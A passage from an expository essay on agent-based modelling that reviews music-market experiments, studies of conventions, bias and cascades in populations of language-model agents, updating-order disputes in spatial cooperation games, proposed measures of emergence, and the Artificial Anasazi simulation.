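| Experiment 1, eight worlds | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Experiment 1, independent listeners | 0.83 | 0.79 |
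| Experiment 2, eight worlds | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.74 |
| Experiment 2, independent listeners | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The rows for independent listeners show how well a random sample of their downloads matches the ranking of the whole independent group. By the later half, most worlds matched that ranking nearly as well. The correlation rose in all eight worlds of experiment 1 and in seven of the eight in experiment 2. In the remaining world, one song stayed ahead of the song that was most popular in every other world, and van de Rijt admits that this conflicts with his claim.

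Van de Rijt's own experiment ran for longer. About 3,450 people made seven choices, such as between two wallpapers or two pieces of music, after seeing how many others had supposedly chosen each option. He gave the worse option a false head start of about 93% of the votes. The first 100 people picked it about half the time, and later people picked it less often. By the end, the better option was ahead in all seven choices.

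This is good evidence that seeing a popularity count is seldom enough to keep a worse option on top when people can easily consider both. Real markets often don't let them. In a further version, van de Rijt showed each participant only the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. When the worse option started with 93% of the choices, only about 13% of people would get a real choice at first. The worse option then took over in two of the seven cases.

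According to *The marginal majority effect* (2024), a worse option can also stay ahead if even a slim majority strongly sways people. If 45% would choose an option on its merits, but being slightly ahead raises this to 55%, its lead will sustain itself. The study found that markets could get stuck in this way when a slim majority affected choices more than the difference in quality did, and that they corrected themselves when it affected choices less or not at all.

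Van de Rijt's claim is about the ranking of the songs. He does not dispute that social influence made each song's market share unpredictable. The best song could come first in every world and still have 10% of the downloads in one and 25% in another. A forecaster could then correctly predict the winner but badly misjudge how much money it would make.

### A different audience

Salganik and Watts later ran Music Lab again with 2,930 people who were older, more international and more often male than those in experiment 2. They used the same single-column layout, with two worlds and one independent group. Success was about as unequal in the two new worlds as in experiment 2, but different songs succeeded. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2. It came fifth and sixth in the two new worlds.

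A forecaster who had seen experiment 2 could have predicted how unequal the chart in experiment 3 would be, but not which songs would top it, because the correlation between the songs' average ranks in the two experiments was only 0.52. Between experiments 1 and 2, which had similar audiences but different layouts, the correlation was 0.93, although the typical Gini coefficient rose from about 0.34 to about 0.50. A forecaster who had seen experiment 1 could therefore have predicted roughly which songs would do well in experiment 2, but would have underestimated their lead over the others.

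## Can testing one language-model agent predict a population of them?

Dozier had to estimate the thresholds of Korean women from their past behavior, because nobody could ask them beforehand how they would respond to every possible number of adopters. Researchers can ask this of the agents in a newer kind of agent-based model, which uses large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. A language-model agent is a simulated individual that uses such a model to make its decisions. For each decision, the simulation sends the model a written description of the agent's situation, called a prompt, and treats the reply as the agent's action.

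Schelling wrote the rule his agents followed, but a researcher has to discover the rule a language-model agent follows, as with people. The researcher can send the model the same prompt hundreds of times, count the answers, then change one number in the prompt and repeat, whereas a person would remember the earlier questions. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, add that people may behave differently in a laboratory and outside it, while a model given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a population. If researchers can predict any group from its members, they should be able to predict a group of language-model agents.

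### A bias that the first choice does not reveal

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play the naming game, which researchers use to study how conventions form. At each step the program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chooses a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. The prompt gives an agent its last five meetings, including what each side chose, but does not mention a wider group. It describes the game from outside and asks the model to predict a player's next choice, which the program uses as the agent's move.

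Ashery and colleagues ran the game with four models: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group came to use a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, though equally good letters should have won about equally often. The favourites differed between models.

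A group of agents can favour some letters even when the agents individually show no significant preference. To check whether the groups' favourites came from the model's own preferences, Ashery and colleagues looked at the choices of agents with no memories yet. The two newer Llama models did favour some letters, but Llama 2 and Claude showed no significant preference, and their groups still had favourites. When the only options were Q and M, none of the four models showed a significant preference on its first choice, yet the groups mostly settled on M.

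With two letters, the bias appeared by an agent's third choice, when it remembered two meetings. The following figures are for Llama 3.1.

| Choice | What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 50.8% |
| Second | One meeting (average of the four possible memories) | 48.7% |
| Third | Two meetings (average of the eight likeliest memories) | 56.3% |

After one meeting, an agent nearly always keeps a letter that matched and drops one that did not, whether the letter is Q or M. After two failed meetings, it favours M. An agent that first played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next 85% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the opposite history would choose Q 85% of the time, but it does so only 45% of the time. Agents therefore meet M more often and succeed with it more often, and the group shifts towards M.

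Ashery and colleagues conclude that the collective bias is not easy to deduce from isolated agents. This is right if an isolated agent is one with an empty memory. But a researcher could find the lopsided response to two failed meetings in a single agent by giving it an invented history. Under Broad's definition, the group's bias would not be emergent, since he allowed people to study the parts in other arrangements as well as "in isolation".

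A convention's strength is just as hard to predict from an agent's first choice. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played one letter to groups that had already agreed on the other. The share of the group that the newcomers had to make up to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started with the weaker letter as their convention abandoned it without any newcomers.

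### From one agent's memories to a million agents

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the group from one agent's full set of responses. They limited the game to two words, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, they recorded the model's probabilities for the two words in a table. Simulated agents could then use the table instead of calling the model. The results closely matched those of groups that did call the model, and this method let the researchers simulate up to a million agents.

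They tried eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", with four models. Groups sometimes exaggerated the preference that single agents showed in their first choice, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that single agents lacked. For example, single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

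Group size also affected the outcome. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they agreed on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100, and every time in groups of 1,000. For some combinations of model and words, the outcome was already certain with two agents, while for one it still depended on chance with about 10,000. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their first choice, but groups of six or more reversed this preference.

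Flint and colleagues explained the certainty of large groups with a mean-field theory, in which only the average mix of partners matters. If x<sub>k</sub> is the share of agents in memory state k, then

dx<sub>k</sub>/dt = −x<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> x<sub>j</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(i, j)

where P<sub>k</sub>(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term takes every agent out of its old state when its turn comes, and the second puts each agent into the state that its latest meeting produces. All the P<sub>k</sub> come from the table of one agent's responses. The equation has no randomness in it, and every group starts with empty memories, so an infinitely large group can only go one way. In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can carry everyone to the other word.

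The theory also accounts for the exceptions, the large groups of Llama agents that never agreed on "less" or "more". According to the equation, a group that has nearly agreed on either word drifts away from it, so both words stay in use.

Flint and colleagues cite Anderson and write that more is different for language-model populations. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher, says in a press release by Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, that "You cannot understand a traffic jam by studying one car". That is true if the car is studied alone, but the jam on the ring road followed from the number of cars and the way drivers respond to one another. The naming-game team similarly deduced the behaviour of the whole group from one agent's responses. The group's choice differs from the agent's first choice, as in Anderson's title, but constructionism, the claim he denied,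 holds up well here.

The outcome also depends on which agents meet. In the populations described so far, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead placed agents on networks, where each had its own neighbours. Some Llama populations could then agree on one word from the pair "young" and "old", which they had failed to do before, but only on networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours. When each agent's number of neighbours stayed the same but the neighbours changed over time, no population of 1,000 to 100,000 agents agreed.

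### How strongly an agent follows a majority

Agents in the naming game see only their own past, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that see everyone's current opinion. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". At each step the program picks one agent, shows it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support.

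Let m be the average opinion, counting one side as +1 and the other as −1, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everybody is on the first side. For nine of ten models (GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception), the probability that an agent picks the first side was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the others. If 60% of the others hold the first opinion, then m = 0.2, and an agent adopts that opinion 55% of the time with β = 0.5, just under 60% with β = 1, and about 69% with β = 2. Each update therefore pulls the group back towards an even split if β is below 1, while a majority grows if β is above 1.

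The same formula describes the Curie–Weiss model, a simplified magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use its theory, which also shows when a group becomes unanimous. Even in a unanimous group, an agent dissents with a probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so in a group of N agents the expected number of dissenters falls below one when β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

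In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. A GPT-4 Turbo group took about as long to agree as the magnet theory predicted.

But for most models, β fell as the list of other agents grew longer, although the models could still count the opinions about as well. Llama 3 agents could reach unanimity in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. A forecast for a group of 100 could therefore be badly wrong if it used a β measured in a group of ten, so β has to be measured at the group size being forecast.

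### Two contacts out of ten, twenty out of a hundred

In a group where everyone sees everyone, each agent sees the same number of others. On a social network that number varies, since some people follow three accounts and others follow 150. Baumann and Starnini asked whether this matters. Their 1,000 agents each decide whether to share a political post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. Two of the posts are "Migration must be stopped." and "Migration must be limited." The others are about defunding the police and the right to own a gun.

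The prompt gives the model the role of a social media user trying to maximise engagement, shows it the post, and adds that m of the k peers it follows support the post. The model answers YES or NO. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing the post. In each round, every agent whose contacts have newly shared the post decides again, and the process ends when nobody new shares. An agent that has shared cannot undo this, and one that declines has no memory of declining.

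The researchers used three kinds of network. Two linked agents at random, with an average of two links per agent in one and five in the other. The third added agents one at a time and linked each to three existing agents, which gave a few agents very many contacts. For each post and network, the researchers ran 100 cascades from each of about a dozen starting shares.

Then they measured a single agent's response, f(m, k), which is the probability that it shares the post at one decision if m of its k contacts have shared it. They sent mistral:7b, a small open model, 200 identical queries for every value of m at each of 147 values of k up to 155, or about two million queries per post.

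When two of ten contacts have shared a post, the agent shares it at most 1% of the time, whatever the post. When 20 of 100 have, which is the same fraction, it shares between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The next table gives the point at which an agent becomes more likely than not to share.

| Number of contacts | Fraction of them that must have shared | Roughly how many that is |
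|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% | 6 or 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | 12 to 18 |

Modellers who use thresholds usually assume that people respond either to a fixed fraction of their contacts, which would make the middle column constant, or to a fixed number of them, which would make the last column constant. Neither column is constant, so these agents fit neither assumption.

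The choice of post affects sharing most when an agent has few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts has shared the post about guns, the agent shares it 82% of the time, but it shares each of the other posts at most 23% of the time. If everyone on a sparse network has three contacts, a new sharer has two besides the one that passed the post on. Each sharer of the gun post therefore produces about 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 others at first, and the post spreads. For the other posts, the figure is at most 0.46, and a small cascade dies out. On the sparsest network in the study, the gun post was the only one that could spread from 1.6% of agents to most of the population (73%).

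### Predicting the cascade without the model

To predict a cascade, Baumann and Starnini first had to allow for agents deciding several times. An agent with m sharing contacts has usually decided once when there was one, again when there were two, and so on. The probability that it has shared by now is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For instance, if the probabilities with one, two and three sharing contacts were 10%, 30% and 50%, F would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 69%. Such an agent behaves as if it had drawn one of Granovetter's thresholds at random before the cascade began.

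The next step is a mean-field theory for networks that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in 2007. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and ρ<sub>0</sub> the share of agents that start the cascade. Then

q = ρ<sub>0</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>0</sub>) Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> A(k, q)

The agent at the end of the link either started the cascade or joined it. The probability that this agent has k contacts is w<sub>k</sub>. For well-connected agents, this is higher than their share of the population, because more links lead to them. A(k, q) is the average of F over the possible numbers of sharers among the agent's other k − 1 contacts, if each has shared with probability q. We start with q = 0, put the result back into the right-hand side, and repeat until it stops changing. The equation is Granovetter's rule r = F(r), adapted to people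 who see only their own contacts. A similar sum gives the final size of the cascade.

The theory needs no further queries to the model, and it predicted cascades in the full populations well, including whether a post spread widely and how large a start it needed to do so. The main exception was the post about the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

Baumann and Starnini point out that this agreement is expected. Each decision in the population uses the same prompt as the test, has no memory, and depends only on the post, m and k. If the test covers all of these, the population adds little except the network, which the theory accounts for. The study is more informative about how easily the prediction fails when the test leaves something out.

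### What an average throws away

Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured curves over all the values of k, the number of contacts, that occurred in a network. This gave every agent the same response to a given fraction of sharers, however many contacts it had. On the network with a few very well-connected agents, the average was far too high. Only 11% of agents there have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of the average because they have so many different values of k. They also need a smaller fraction of sharers. The averaged agents spread every post from almost no initial sharers, whereas the real cascades needed 4% to 13% of agents to start them.

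On the sparsest network, the averaged prediction erred in the opposite direction and missed the gun post's large cascade. The average response to one sharer among three contacts was 45%, but the measured response was 82%. Other ways of averaging reduced the error but did not remove it. Giving every agent the response of an agent with 155 contacts was usually even less accurate, although this resembles testing an agent in one large group.

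The error disappears if every agent has the same number of contacts, and grows as the numbers become more unequal. Baumann and Starnini showed that no correction factor based only on the network exists. Two posts can depend on k equally strongly overall but at different values of m and k, and a cascade passes through only some of these values. On the same network, the ratio of the error to the strength of this dependence differed between posts by a factor of about two. Errors also grow near the tipping point, where each extra sharer sets off a long chain of others. The multiplier is 1 + G + G² + …, where G is the average number of further sharing links that each new one causes. Rifaki used a similar sum for chains of moves in Schelling's model.

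Baumann and Starnini conclude that an agent's response depends on its situation as well as on the agent itself. The rule for how an agent responds to others therefore has to include everything in its situation that changes its behaviour. Knowing the rule for ten contacts is not enough to know it for a hundred. Baumann and Starnini still found the whole rule by testing one agent at a time, without observing a group.

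### Better at individuals, worse at the group

Predicting each agent more accurately does not always give a better forecast of the group. Suppose 50 agents each have a 90% chance of answering yes, and another 50 each have a 10% chance. On average, 50 will say yes. A forecaster who gives every agent a 50% chance gets this average exactly right, because the underestimates for the first group cancel the overestimates for the second. Another forecaster, who gives the first group 90% and the second 30%, is closer for every agent but expects 60 to say yes, because all of the errors are overestimates.

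*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) reanalysed data from *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), which had fitted a model of magnets to the opinions of language-model agents. The earlier paper had predicted how groups would answer questions that were not used to fit the model, and how they would answer on kinds of network that were not used either. Itkin compared predictors that had different information on 9,455 of the runs, in each of which 32 agents updated a yes-or-no opinion eight times.

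Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of that agent in all 16 settings Itkin tested. It also improved forecasts of the group for new questions when the results were pooled, but how much it helped depended on what was new. Information about past opinions helped less reliably. In early tests it appeared to help with one model and hurt with another, but a further test on 24 new statements did not confirm this difference.

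A forecaster that predicts individuals well can still predict a group badly, because each prediction affects the next. If it wrongly predicts that one agent says yes, its predictions for that agent's neighbours will be responses to the mistake. Probability theory limits the error. If D measures how far the predicted histories diverge from the true ones, the error in any group average is at most the average's full range multiplied by √(D/2). Better predictions of individuals lower this limit, but the actual error can still increase while staying within it.

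D also adds up over agents and rounds. A run of 32 agents and eight rounds has 256 predictions. If each added only 0.01 to D, the ceiling would be 1.13 times the full range, which rules out nothing. Itkin therefore recommends checking group forecasts directly against groups.

### Copies of a single model

Testing one agent predicts the group as well as it does partly because every agent in these studies' forecasts runs on the same model with nearly the same prompt. People differ from one another, so testing one resident of Chicago would not predict the city's behavior. Predicting a population of mixed models would require measuring each model's response separately.

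Baumann and Starnini used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory and hardly any personality. Real agents may remember past exchanges, see who shared a post, and read the sharer's comments. Each of these details adds to the situations a test has to cover, and the number grows quickly. In the naming game, the 1,365 possible memory states with two words would become about ten billion with ten words. Baumann and Starnini suggest adding one detail at a time until the predicted and simulated groups agree, which would show how much of an agent's situation affects the group's behaviour. For agents that hold long conversations, no one has shown that this would lead to a test short enough to carry out.

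In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents, and that they should study agent societies for their own sake, not as simulations of human society. The naming-game and cascade studies count against the first claim in cases where the tests of single agents covered the situations those agents met in the population. The second claim is easier to accept, because none of these results is evidence about people.

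Human groups are more varied than groups of language-model agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as acting like an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Of the 21 simulation studies the paper reviews, fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. This matters for riot models like Granovetter's, where the spread of thresholds can decide the outcome.

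A more radical objection is that language-model agents have nothing at stake. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that cooperating, cheating and punishing cheats only make sense for someone who could gain by acting against the group. A model trained to predict text can describe such conflicts without being a party to them. On this view, the prompt in the naming game makes each agent an observer who predicts a player's move.

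Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents from three models, in groups of four that drew on a shared store. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period, and dropped out if the reserve ran out. An agent had to take at least 13.75 units per period on average to last all eight periods. Between 22% and 32% of these agents, depending on the model, took too little and ran out. No agent in any version had a policy of taking as much as possible, whereas about 30% of people in similar experiments contribute nothing to the group.

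The pilot can't support the argument, as Downes and colleagues largely admit. Their program granted every request in full, so agents couldn't hurt one another by being greedy and had nothing to cheat on. The agents may also have been alike because they came from the same model. The contrast with older models is doubtful too. They call Schelling's agents crude but "interested", yet a Schelling agent moves because its program contains a rule for moving, and it has no more to lose than a language model does.

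To forecast how a group of language-model agents will behave, a researcher only needs to measure how the agents respond to their situation, whether or not they have interests. The objection that they lack interests matters when the researcher wants to use them in place of people, for example to learn whether a village would overfish its lake. The researcher would then need to know that the agents limit their fishing for the same reasons as the villagers, and even a perfect prediction of the simulated village would not show that.

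## How can a claim that a pattern emerged be tested in a model?

When 24 language-model agents all settle on the letter M, or 60 cars form a queue on a ring road, a modeller may say that the pattern emerged from the agents' interaction. Others can check this claim by changing one thing and rerunning the model. Modellers usually define the pattern without mentioning the rules, remove the interaction, vary the settings and random seeds, change the order in which agents act, and have someone else rebuild the program.

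### Checking a traffic jam

On the ring road, with its 60 cars and 100 spaces, it is better to measure a jam by counting the cars standing still at each tick, because anyone can make the same count on a real road or in a different model. If a modeller instead defined a jam as "drivers obeying the rule to wait", the program would contain a jam by definition.

One test is to remove the interaction between agents and check whether the pattern remains. In a traffic model, we can let the cars drive through one another. Every car then moves at every tick and no jam forms, so the jam depends on how drivers respond to each other. Some striking patterns remain without interaction. If a hundred people in a square open their umbrellas within a minute, a model in which nobody can see anybody else reproduces the pattern as long as it includes the rain, because each person is responding to the rain.

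Next, we can vary the random seed and the number of cars, N. When N is above 50, at least 2N − 100 cars must wait, whatever the seed.

Changing the order of action has a much bigger effect. Suppose the drivers take turns within each tick, starting with a car that has a gap in front and working backwards round the ring. The first car moves and frees its space, the car behind moves up, and so on, so all 60 cars move at every tick. If the turns go forwards round the ring instead, nearly every driver decides before the car ahead has moved, and at least 19 cars wait at each tick.

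The drivers follow the same rule in all these versions, so the 20 stationary cars that we found by subtraction depend on everybody moving at once. The version without any waiting is the least realistic, because real drivers take a moment to notice that the car ahead has gone. But the modeller has to know this and build it in, because it doesn't follow from "move if there is space".

### Cooperation that depended on a clock

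The best-known dispute about the order of action began with Nowak and May's 1992 model, in which players on a square grid always cooperate or always defect. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, describes how each player plays the prisoner's dilemma with itself and all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. A cooperator gets 1 point from each cooperator it plays, a defector gets b points (where b is more than 1), and nobody gets anything from a defector. All the players then update at the same moment, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

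We can see why the timing matters from a straight border between cooperators and defectors, with b set to 1.9 and eight neighbours for each player. A cooperator on the border scores 6, from itself and five cooperating neighbours. A defector on the border has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.9 = 5.7. Every defector in that row therefore has cooperating neighbours that score higher than any defector nearby. If everybody updates at once, the cooperators advance by a whole row.

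If players update one at a time, the first defector to switch to cooperating has defectors on three sides and scores only 4. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours each and score 7.6, while the best cooperator it can see scores 7, so it goes back to defecting on its next turn. Defection can still spread from corners, because a defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.5, more than the 9 points that a cooperator gets when surrounded by cooperators. Its cooperating neighbours therefore copy it whether they update together or separately.

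Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), tested a symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had found, in which cooperators and defectors both survive. They put one defector in the middle of a 99-by-99 grid of players who otherwise all cooperated. With simultaneous updating they got the same pattern. When they let at most one player update at a time, everybody was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same thing happened from every starting state that included a defector.

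They argued that people and animals seldom act in time with a global clock, so a simulation of them should not either. They also found that when players updated one at a time but relied on old scores, more of them ended up cooperating, and cooperation increased with the length of the delay.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that the benefit of spatial structure was robust across a variety of scenarios, according to *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008). *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009) adds that they found cooperation under one-at-a-time updating for some values of b. The 2009 paper treats simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating as unrealistic extremes. In its model, each player updates with probability p at each step, so p = 1 is Nowak and May's schedule and a p close to 0 is almost the same as Huberman and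 Glance's.

The schedule can also have the opposite effect. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would prefer the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay there. In EvoLudo's online tutorial *Cooperation in structured populations*, where players cooperate with some probability, placing them on a grid promotes cooperation in this game only if they do not all update at the same time.

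Nowak and May's critics were therefore right that one-at-a-time updating can destroy cooperation, but it doesn't always do so. A modeller who claims that living near one another makes people cooperate has to show that it does so under the updating schedules people might actually follow.

### Putting a number on emergence

These checks tell us which parts of a model a pattern depends on, but somebody still has to recognise the pattern. Some researchers would like to replace this judgement with a measurement. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi (2025), in *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain*, propose the formula

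G = −Σ P(x, y) log<sub>2</sub> P(x | y)

where x is the state of a cell (1 if occupied, 0 if empty), y is the state of the cell next to it in a chosen direction, P(x, y) is how often the two occur together, and P(x | y) is how often x occurs given y. G is the number of bits of uncertainty that remain about a cell once we know its neighbour. With two states it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose eight cells form a ring, four of them are occupied, and y is the cell to the right.

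| Ring | What the right-hand neighbour tells us | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | The cell is always the opposite | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | The cell is the same three times out of four | 0.81 |
| 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | The cell is the same half the time | 1 |

For the middle ring, G = −(3/4 × log<sub>2</sub> 3/4 + 1/4 × log<sub>2</sub> 1/4) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81. The third ring gets the highest possible score even though it is perfectly regular, because its pattern only appears at distances of more than one cell. A large ring filled by tossing a coin for each cell would also score close to 1.

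Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi tried the measure on agents who look for another agent and step towards it, or step at random if they see nobody. By changing how the agents see and whether two of them can share a cell, they got four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the agents do | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Collapse into one point and stop | 0.119 |
| Periodic | Form clusters that move back and forth | 0.135 |
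| Complex | Wander about together as a group | 0.928 |
| Chaotic | Show no recognisable pattern | 0.978 |

The chaotic agents score highest, so a high score indicates disorder rather than emergence. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi accept that the measure captures "the degree of spatial disorder", though they also present it as a way to quantify emergence. The behaviour they find most interesting is the group that wanders as one, yet it scores only 0.05 below agents who show no pattern. To tell these two apart, they had to plot the agents' average position, which travels a long way when the group wanders together and stays near the start when there is no pattern.

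A low score is also hard to interpret. One agent on a ring of 100 cells gives a G of 0.08 wherever it stands, because nearly every cell is empty and therefore easy to guess. The convergent agents may score so low partly because they occupy so few cells. The formula also does not include the rules, so it cannot distinguish agents who gathered by following one another from agents the programmer placed together.

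*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, a review by Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes another approach, Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence, which compares how strongly causes determine effects at different levels. In the village whose drivers copy yesterday's majority, it is easier to predict which side most drivers will choose tomorrow than which side any one driver will choose, so a description of the whole village is more reliable than a description of a single driver. But this doesn't make the custom hard to deduce, since we worked it out from the drivers' rule.

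### Who has to be surprised?

In 1999 the computer scientists Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère proposed a test of emergence called "design, observation, surprise". A designer describes the local interactions in one language, and an observer who knows the design describes the large-scale behaviour in another. The behaviour is emergent if the observer is surprised because the link between the two descriptions is not obvious. The Heroes and Cowards model passes easily because its spirals are not obvious from the formulas.

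The obvious objection, as with Chalmers's weak emergence, is that observers differ. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, go further and argue that emergence is ultimately subjective. They imagine six dots, evenly spaced, moving round a circle at the same speed. An observer who sees only the dots cannot tell which of these is happening:

| What makes the dots circle | Is it emergent, according to Vega and Nowzari? |
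|---|---|
| They are parts of one rigid rotating object | No |
| They follow fixed paths, or an outside force carries them | Only nominally |
| Each robot turns one way if it sees another robot ahead, and the other way if not | Yes, weakly |
| Each robot steers to keep its distance from a central target and from its neighbours | Yes, weakly |

Vega and Nowzari use "weakly" to mean that the robots respond to one another, which is not Bedau's sense of the word.

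Their example is convincing about what a person can learn by watching, but it doesn't make emergence subjective. Whether the robots respond to one another is a fact about the robots, which anyone can check by opening them up, just as anyone can read the program of an agent-based model. The observer's knowledge matters much more when the test requires surprise, because surprise depends on the observer.

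Modellers can make surprise a less subjective test of emergence by asking people who know the rules to write down forecasts before the run. The forecasts might still depend on who makes them, but nobody can claim afterwards to have known the outcome all along. If most of a group of skilled forecasters got the outcome wrong, that would be better evidence of emergence than one programmer's surprise.

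### From the pattern back to the parts

Vega and Nowzari's circle also shows the risk of inferring a mechanism from the pattern it produces. If four different mechanisms produce exactly the same movement, building one of them does not establish which one operates in a real flock. Epstein used Barnsley's fern to make this point about his own method.

Barnsley's procedure for drawing the fern starts with a single dot. At each step it picks one of four formulas at random and uses it to calculate where the next dot goes. One formula, used about 85% of the time, maps the whole fern onto a slightly smaller copy of itself higher up the stem. Two others map the fern onto its lowest left and right leaflets, and the last squashes it into the stem. Nothing in the formulas corresponds to a cell or to sunlight, and the dots land all over the fern from the start. Comparing only the finished picture with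 a real fern would not reveal this, so it helps to compare how a pattern forms as well as the result.

Artificial Anasazi, the simulation of farmers in Long House Valley, had to match five centuries of history, not just the final state. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (2002), Axtell, Epstein and colleagues improved on the early version, which had far too many people. Each simulated household has five members and needs 800 kg of maize a year. If its stores and expected harvest fall short, it moves to the nearest free plot that could produce enough, or leaves the valley if there is none. A household splits when a daughter marries.

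The team let households differ in when they stopped having children, when they died out and how often they split. This added six adjustable parameters, and the average harvest and its variability brought the total to eight. The team then searched for the values that brought the simulated number of households closest to the archaeological record.

The simulated population followed the historical rise and fall closely, though it was somewhat too low for the first two centuries and too high just after 1100. The simulated settlements clustered along the boundaries between types of land, as the real ones had, and moved gradually north. Axtell and colleagues wrote that differences between the agents were crucial to the model's accuracy.

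Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and came to a different conclusion. The fit depended on two of the numbers, which adjust the valley's carrying capacity (how many households its land can feed). Assuming that the population always equalled the carrying capacity gave nearly as good a fit as simulating the households.

A short calculation shows how much those two numbers do. In Janssen's version, the basic harvest from a plot is

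y × q × H

where y is the usual yield for that type of land in that year's weather, q is the quality of the particular plot, and H is the harvest adjustment. The best fit came with H at 0.56. On the best land in the wettest years, y is 1,201 kg, so a plot of average quality (q = 1) produces 1,201 × 0.56 = 673 kg, which is not enough for one household. Only unusually good plots can support anybody. The number of such plots depends on H and on how much the plots vary, and it rises and falls with the weather.

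The simulated population follows the historical one largely because the number of good plots also follows the historical population. Many other rules for households would have given much the same curve, as long as people settled quickly wherever they could eat. For example, Janssen's best settings closely match those of Axtell and colleagues on the harvest, with H at 0.6 and variability at 0.4 in both, but Janssen's households die out at 38 instead of at various ages between 30 and 36, and they split more often.

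The match in the number of households is therefore good evidence about the climate and the land, but weak evidence about how the Anasazi made decisions. The settlement maps could provide more evidence about the households' rules, because the valley's total doesn't show where households lived.

Rebuilding the model also exposed gaps in its description. Janssen found that the article describes households eating their stores month by month, while the program works in whole years, and followed the program. A user of CoMSES Net's *Artificial Anasazi 1.1.0*, a public copy of Janssen's version, reproduced the published results. The user also noticed that the default setting joins the opposite edges of the map, so a household looking for the nearest free plot might find one on the far side of the valley.

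Like the early version, the improved model left some people in the valley after 1300, and the team again concluded that something other than food made the last of the Anasazi leave. They suggested that disease might have combined with hunger, or that too few people remained to keep up their institutions. The conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on harvest figures that the team had adjusted to fit the same population record.

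### Searching for the rules

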